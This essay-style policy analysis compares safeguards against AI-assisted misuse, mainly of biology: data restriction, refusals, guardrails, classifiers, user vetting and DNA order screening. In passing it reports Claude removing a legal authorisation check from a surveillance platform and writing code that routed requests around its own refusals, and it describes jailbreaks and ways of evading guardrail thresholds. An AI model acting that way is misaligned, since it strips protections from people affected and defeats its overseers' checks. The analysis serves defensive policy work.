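If each developer filters its own training data, an open-weight model is still cheap to retrain when the missing data are public. The plan would make retraining harder by controlling the data. It would also let approved scientists keep using what others can't. An institution would check who they are and what they are doing, so the AI wouldn't have to guess.

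But the rules would cover only newly created data, so the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to undo their filter would stay public. The plan also assumes that an AI needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do and can't work this out from their genomes alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences how well a virus will thrive, and say they would have to revise the levels if that approach works well enough. Other countries would also need to adopt similar rules, since a laboratory abroad could publish the same measurements. The plan covers only dangerous viruses, so it would do nothing about fraud, hacking or an AI that understands people too well.

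*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic. The genome of the new virus would probably have been at level 1, which requires little more than logged access. Vaccine developers urgently wanted measurements of how the virus attached to human cells and escaped antibodies, but these would have been at level 3 or 4, where each use needs approval. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Somebody would have to decide that the outbreak was significant, and nobody knew that for certain in the first weeks of 2020.

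## When is restricting knowledge the main safeguard, and when do others do more?

Filters and data levels limit what an AI can learn. An operator can also try to make the AI unwilling to help with harm, as most large AI companies do. A goalless AI can't be unwilling in this way, because it isn't trying to bring anything about, including anyone's safety. Designers who remove an AI's motives so that it won't act against people also remove something that can keep it from helping users harm others.

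### Refusing on principle

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Amodei describes it as mostly high-level principles and values, with a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to produce biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should handle less extreme requests by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best reply for the whole group. Under the same guidance, some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm.

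Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to each honest user, and a misuser who gets it does 5 million units of harm. If one in a million people asking is a misuser, the expected harm per answer is 5 units, so Claude should refuse. If the misuser could do only 5,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.005 units, so Claude should answer. A goalless AI could do this calculation, but it would have no preference for acting on the result.

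In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a narrower standard. An AI agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law, and should refuse orders to break it. They are most concerned about high-stakes settings such as government, where rulers would have to worry that an AI might refuse an illegal order, as they now worry that soldiers might.

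Requiring an AI to follow the law is a weaker safeguard when the AI only answers questions. It's legal to tell someone how busy a museum gallery will be, and in many legal systems a person who helps a criminal without knowing about the crime commits no offence. A law-following AI would have no reason to refuse a thief's question without some sign of what the thief intended.

A goalless AI can still learn to refuse. A text predictor can learn that a refusal follows a request for a weapon, just as it learns that an answer follows a question, without having any opinion about weapons. But it has no reason to refuse a request unlike anything in its training, whereas an AI that cares about harm might notice that the request leads to harm.

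Trained values have been less dependable than this contrast suggests. Claude removed the legal authorisation check from the Malian surveillance platform because the user asked it to. It also wrote much of the code that routed virologists' requests around its own refusals. Amodei accepts that people can "jailbreak" any model by finding a way of asking that gets past its training. Giving up values therefore removes a useful defence, but one that already fails quite often.

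More dependable values might bring back the original worry about AI, because an AI that cares about preventing harm has a goal, and Bostrom's argument about resisting shutdown applies to that goal too. A rule against taking part in harm seems less risky than a goal of preventing it, because the AI can always obey the rule by doing nothing.

### Aligned with whom?

Making an AI do what people want might increase misuse. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They consider a future AI that surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. If it isn't aligned, it may take power from humanity, for the reasons Bostrom gave. If it is aligned, it will pursue its users' aims even when those are thoughtless or malicious, and a small group with sole access could use it to dominate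 everyone else. This kind of misuse seems to require a fair degree of alignment, because nobody could set up a dictatorship with an AI that ignored their instructions.

They treat the trade-off as an empirical matter that depends on the technique. In principle, a technique could make an AI takeover less likely without making the AI more useful to a tyrant. But they argue that many current techniques, and the improvements they can foresee, plausibly do raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. To reduce that risk, they recommend making models harder to manipulate, using control methods that don't rely on the AI's goals being good, and above all better governance.

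Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma between AI takeover and human misuse of AI, and they assume that the AI pursues goals. A goalless AI removes the risk of takeover but leaves the full risk of misuse, because it would answer a tyrant's questions as accurately as anyone else's.

Whether alignment increases misuse depends on whose wishes the AI follows. If it follows the user's, it helps a thief. If it follows the operator's rules, it can refuse the thief but will serve an operator with harmful aims. If it cares about people in general, it may refuse both, but someone had to train it to care, and the same methods could have made it loyal to one person. When OpenAI accidentally reversed the ratings used in training, the model learned the opposite of what was intended, which shows how little these methods depend on the aim.

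The worry is therefore most serious about people who control the training. An ordinary user of a hosted model, which runs on the operator's computers, can only try to talk it out of its values. Anyone with modest technical skill can replace an open-weight model's values using the developer's own methods. AI should not be kept unreliable to stop tyrants from using it, because an unreliable AI will also fail to follow doctors' instructions.

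### A guardrail instead of values

Scientist AI relies on a guardrail to do what values do in Claude. For each question, the guardrail compares the chance of a specified harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, where

log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

excess = log-odds(harm if it answers) − log-odds(harm if it stays silent)

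The system withholds the answer if the excess reaches a threshold, α. A negative excess counts as zero.

Suppose the chance that someone steals the painting this month is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 3 in 1,000 if it provides a plan. The excess is about 1.1. If α is 0.7, which allows the odds of harm to roughly double, the system withholds the plan. The crowd forecast might raise the chance only to 1.05 in 1,000, an excess of about 0.05, so the system would release the forecast.

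The guardrail compares answering with staying silent, so it measures marginal risk. It should allow a fact that every library holds, because withholding it would hardly change what happens. But silence isn't always safe. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may need the answer within minutes, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

When the chances are small, log-odds also treat equal proportional increases about the same. A rise from 1 in a million to 3 in a million gives about the same excess as a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, though it adds far less absolute risk. That strictness seems right for preventing an epidemic, but excessive for preventing the theft of a painting. To avoid infinite values, the design replaces any probability below a chosen floor with the floor. If the floor were 1 in 100,000, a rise from 1 to 3 in a million wouldn't register, so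 for rare catastrophes the floor may matter as much as α.

A patient misuser could stay below the threshold on every question. Even with a much stricter α of 0.05, fifty answers could add nearly 2.5 in total, which would multiply the odds of harm by about 12. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing an overall limit among the answers or keeping a running total, but leave the details for future work. If the operator divided an overall limit of 0.7 equally among fifty answers, each could add only 0.014. The guardrail would then block the crowd forecast for both the thief and the curator. A running total would also have to track the thief across accounts.

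The designers choose which harm to check for, the threshold for each answer and the overall limit. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm is a normative decision that people should make. They add that a definition that could withstand determined attempts to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They also require the software around the Predictor to use explicit, audited criteria.

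An auditor can check the threshold in a guardrail program more easily than an AI's values, which nobody can read directly. But an operator can change the threshold just as easily. An intelligence service that ran its own Scientist AI could leave surveillance out of the list of harms, and the guardrail would then not block it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. That instruction may not work under pressure, but a guardrail has no equivalent protection against its own operator, because it blocks only the harms the operator has chosen.

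### Watching the questions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides safeguards into technical ones, which developers use to stop people from getting harmful help, and societal ones, which lie outside the model and its surrounding system. Classifiers are among the most important technical safeguards. Anthropic has used one since mid-2025 to detect and block answers related to biological weapons. Amodei says these classifiers have generally held up well against sophisticated attacks.

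Classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. At that rate, a company that spent $2 billion a year answering users would spend nearly $100 million of it on classifiers. If it switched them off, it would keep the savings, but everyone would share the risk of an attack. Every company has this incentive whatever its rivals do, and Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma that no company can solve alone. He would start by requiring companies to be open about their safeguards, though he thinks the time for specific laws on biological weapons may be near.

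Classifiers also have to find a few misusers among many honest users. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest will flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged conversations will be dangerous. The operator can't treat every flagged user as a criminal, so it needs other information to tell them apart.

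Still, a hosted model gives its operator a chance to notice a pattern, close accounts and warn others. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic's five biology cases intensified the debate over slowing AI progress. Nobody would have known about those cases if the scientists had used a model on their own computers.

### Checking the users

An operator can check who its users are before they ask anything. For example, it could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted scientists the full version. Removable modules like the ones Roland and colleagues tested could make this cheaper, because the operator would need to train only one model.

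Vetting reduces the main drawback of restriction, which is that it keeps knowledge from honest users. In the earlier example, a filter denied a fact to 9,999 honest people for every misuser. Vetting that admits 90 percent of those honest people would deny it to about 1,000. If it also wrongly admits one misuser in five, the operator loses a fifth of the filter's protection. That looks worthwhile for most knowledge but perhaps not for the most dangerous, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

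Companies have begun to do something similar. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and some other biological research abilities of its most capable model from general users. Steph Guerra of RAND wants a similar approach to data, in which large public projects collect what medicine needs and access to the data most open to misuse is tiered.

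Vetting works poorly against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher linked to the anthrax attacks, would have passed almost any check of his employer and qualifications. Vetting also requires the operator to keep the full model secure, because anyone with a stolen copy could use it without being vetted.

### Checking the materials

Someone who wants to make a virus may have to order DNA from a company that makes custom sequences. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the sequence of a pandemic flu virus. He supports mandatory screening of orders, but only as a complement to safeguards on AI models.

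The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, explains that American rules have improved screening for federally funded research but don't bind all private suppliers. This partial coverage is a serious weakness, because even if 36 of the 38 suppliers had refused the order, a persistent buyer could have kept trying until one of the other two accepted. The Belfer Center therefore wants suppliers to verify their customers and report suspicious orders. With a shared reporting system, each refusal would make the next attempt riskier for the buyer.

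Screening also has to keep up with AI. Suppliers mostly compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an experiment in which protein-design software produced variants that the screening programs didn't reliably catch. The researchers then helped fix the gap. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists won't suffice once novel organisms are fairly easy to design, though it judged designing them to be well beyond the AI systems of its time.

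Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences like screening by suppliers, because they hold that safety isn't a property of a model. A supplier sees the order, the customer and the delivery address, and the AI may know none of these.

The best reply is that some useful facts about a model don't depend on its setting. An open-weight model that has never learned a dangerous method lacks it wherever it runs, at least until someone trains it further. Its developer can't make everyone who runs a copy use a classifier, a moderator or a DNA supplier that screens orders. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about email fraud, but their argument is much weaker for rare technical knowledge that has few innocent uses and no dependable check on its later use.

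### How far would these measures reduce the risk?

The best-known estimates come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), for which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in the year 2028. The median specialist gave the following answers:

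| Scenario | Annual chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI reaches several capability thresholds | 1.5% |
| AI reaches them, with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

AI therefore adds 1.2 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 1.1 of them, or about 92 percent. One threshold was AI matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but a follow-up test showed that AI had already done it.

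The forecast combines model safeguards with DNA screening, so it doesn't show which reduces the risk more. The earlier rule for comparing a filter with a later check gives a rough estimate. AI accounts for 80 percent of the risk in these figures, so a filter that removed 80 percent of AI's contribution would cut the annual chance from 1.5 to 0.54 percent. A check on materials would have to stop 64 percent of all attempts to achieve the same reduction, and 73 percent to reach the forecast's 0.4 percent.

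These are opinions about events that have rarely or never happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 78 percent of the specialists had doctorates, but expertise in viruses doesn't necessarily make someone good at estimating how attackers will behave. When the institute later showed forecasters the results of the Active Site trial and each other's predictions, their estimates of the risk moved much closer together. They may have learned from the trial, or just adjusted to what everyone else thought.

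RAND's August 2026 analysis, led by Guerra, proposes nine defences that limit access to information or materials, detect misuse, or deter it. It covers only attacks at least about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic. ScholarPeer reports that the analysis sorts possible attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose science is close to America's. Restricting information and materials may stop the individual. A state can get around such restrictions but has more to lose from retaliation, so deterrence works better against it. Some groups with strong ideologies are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

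Restricting what an AI knows belongs to the information part of this plan. Other recent work also treats it as one part of a larger plan. For example, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes removing information in a group of five measures, along with classifiers for biological design software and better tracing of outbreaks. The experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected also favoured layers of defence in both AI and biology.

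Several weak layers of safeguards can protect well together if they fail independently. If each of nine layers stopped half of the attempts that reached it, only 1 in 512 attempts would get through. But suppose half the attackers are novices whom every layer stops, and the other half are experts whom no layer stops. Each layer would still stop half of all attackers when tested alone, but all nine together would also stop only half. Adding a layer therefore helps most when it stops attackers the others miss.

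This is a good reason to combine restriction with refusals on a hosted model, because a prompt that gets past a refusal can't extract knowledge the model lacks. It's also a reason to let AI companies and DNA suppliers share warning signs, as RAND proposes, since a strange question and a strange order may each look innocent on its own. Several of RAND's defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

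### Which safeguard does most in each case?

Restriction differs from refusals and classifiers mainly in how many people can get around it. A rough measure is

protection = share of uplift removed × share of misusers who can't get around the safeguard

Suppose, with invented figures, that refusals and classifiers on a hosted model remove 95 percent of a novice's uplift, but 10 percent of novices get around them. Average uplift then falls by 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 percent. A filter that removes 80 percent of the uplift, and that no user of a hosted model can undo, reduces it by 80 percent. The two offer similar protection, but the filter is worse for honest users.

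Now suppose the developer publishes the model. Perhaps 90 percent of novices who want a copy without refusals can find one, so the protection from refusals falls to about 10 percent. If 10 percent find a copy that somebody has retrained on the missing material, the filter still gives 72 percent protection. Most experts could retrain the model themselves, so the filter's protection against them might be as low as 8 percent.

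The kind of help the misuser needs also matters, because a filter removes facts but leaves general skills. The table below applies these considerations to each combination, with "labour" meaning work the misuser wants the AI to do.

| Model | Misuser | Needs from the AI | Safeguard that does most | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Unskilled | Facts | Refusals and classifiers | Novices often ask openly, and the operator can see the question |
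| Hosted | Unskilled | Labour | Monitoring and limits on accounts | The skills are ordinary, but a large campaign leaves a large record |
| Hosted | Expert | Facts | A filtered public model, with vetted access to the full one | An expert can make a question look innocent, but the public model lacks the answer |
| Hosted | Expert | Labour | Checks on who the user is | Each task may look like normal professional work |
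| Open-weight | Unskilled | Facts | Knowledge restriction | Users can remove refusals and skip classifiers, but few novices can retrain a model |
| Open-weight | Unskilled | Labour | Defences at the target, such as software updates and bank checks | A filter would have to remove skills that everyone uses |
| Open-weight | Expert | Facts | Control of materials | An expert can restore the knowledge but may still need to buy something |
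| Open-weight | Expert | Labour | Defences at the target, and deterrence | The developer has no control over the copy |

Restricting knowledge is clearly the main safeguard only when an unskilled person uses an open-weight model to get facts. When an expert wants facts from a hosted model, restriction and vetting are both main safeguards. In most other cases restriction is at best a useful addition, and it does very little when the misuser needs labour rather than facts.

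Counting rows would understate the importance of restricting knowledge, because the cases aren't equally serious. An unskilled person with an open-weight model is close to the loner Amodei fears, and could cause an epidemic. Amodei expects little from defences after such an attack, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. He is more hopeful about hacking, where defenders might keep pace with attackers. Most of the cases where restriction does little involve crimes that are far more common but usually kill nobody.

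Even for the novice with an open-weight model, better DNA screening could do more than restricting knowledge. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the risk and the filter gives 72 percent protection, the filter prevents 0.8 × 0.72, or about 58 percent, of successful attacks. Compulsory screening that stopped more than 58 percent of attempts would prevent more, and it would also work against experts. Current screening, which 36 of 38 suppliers fail, falls far short of that. Restriction is the main safeguard here partly because governments haven't yet required a check that would be hard to avoid. This comparison applies only to attacks that require made-to-order DNA, and many don't.

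The filter's advantage could also shrink over time. If half of all novices could find a retrained copy, the filter's protection would fall from 72 to 40 percent. Websites that host models could slow the spread of such copies by removing them, but people would still share them privately.

A developer can also keep the parameters private. This keeps refusals, classifiers and vetting in place, but gives the operator more control over who gets the knowledge. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2026) notes that people can change open models and run them without company oversight, and that no single measure can close the resulting gaps. A company can add a classifier to a hosted model the day after it discovers a danger, but it has to decide what to filter from an open-weight model before publication, when it may not yet know what the model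 can do.
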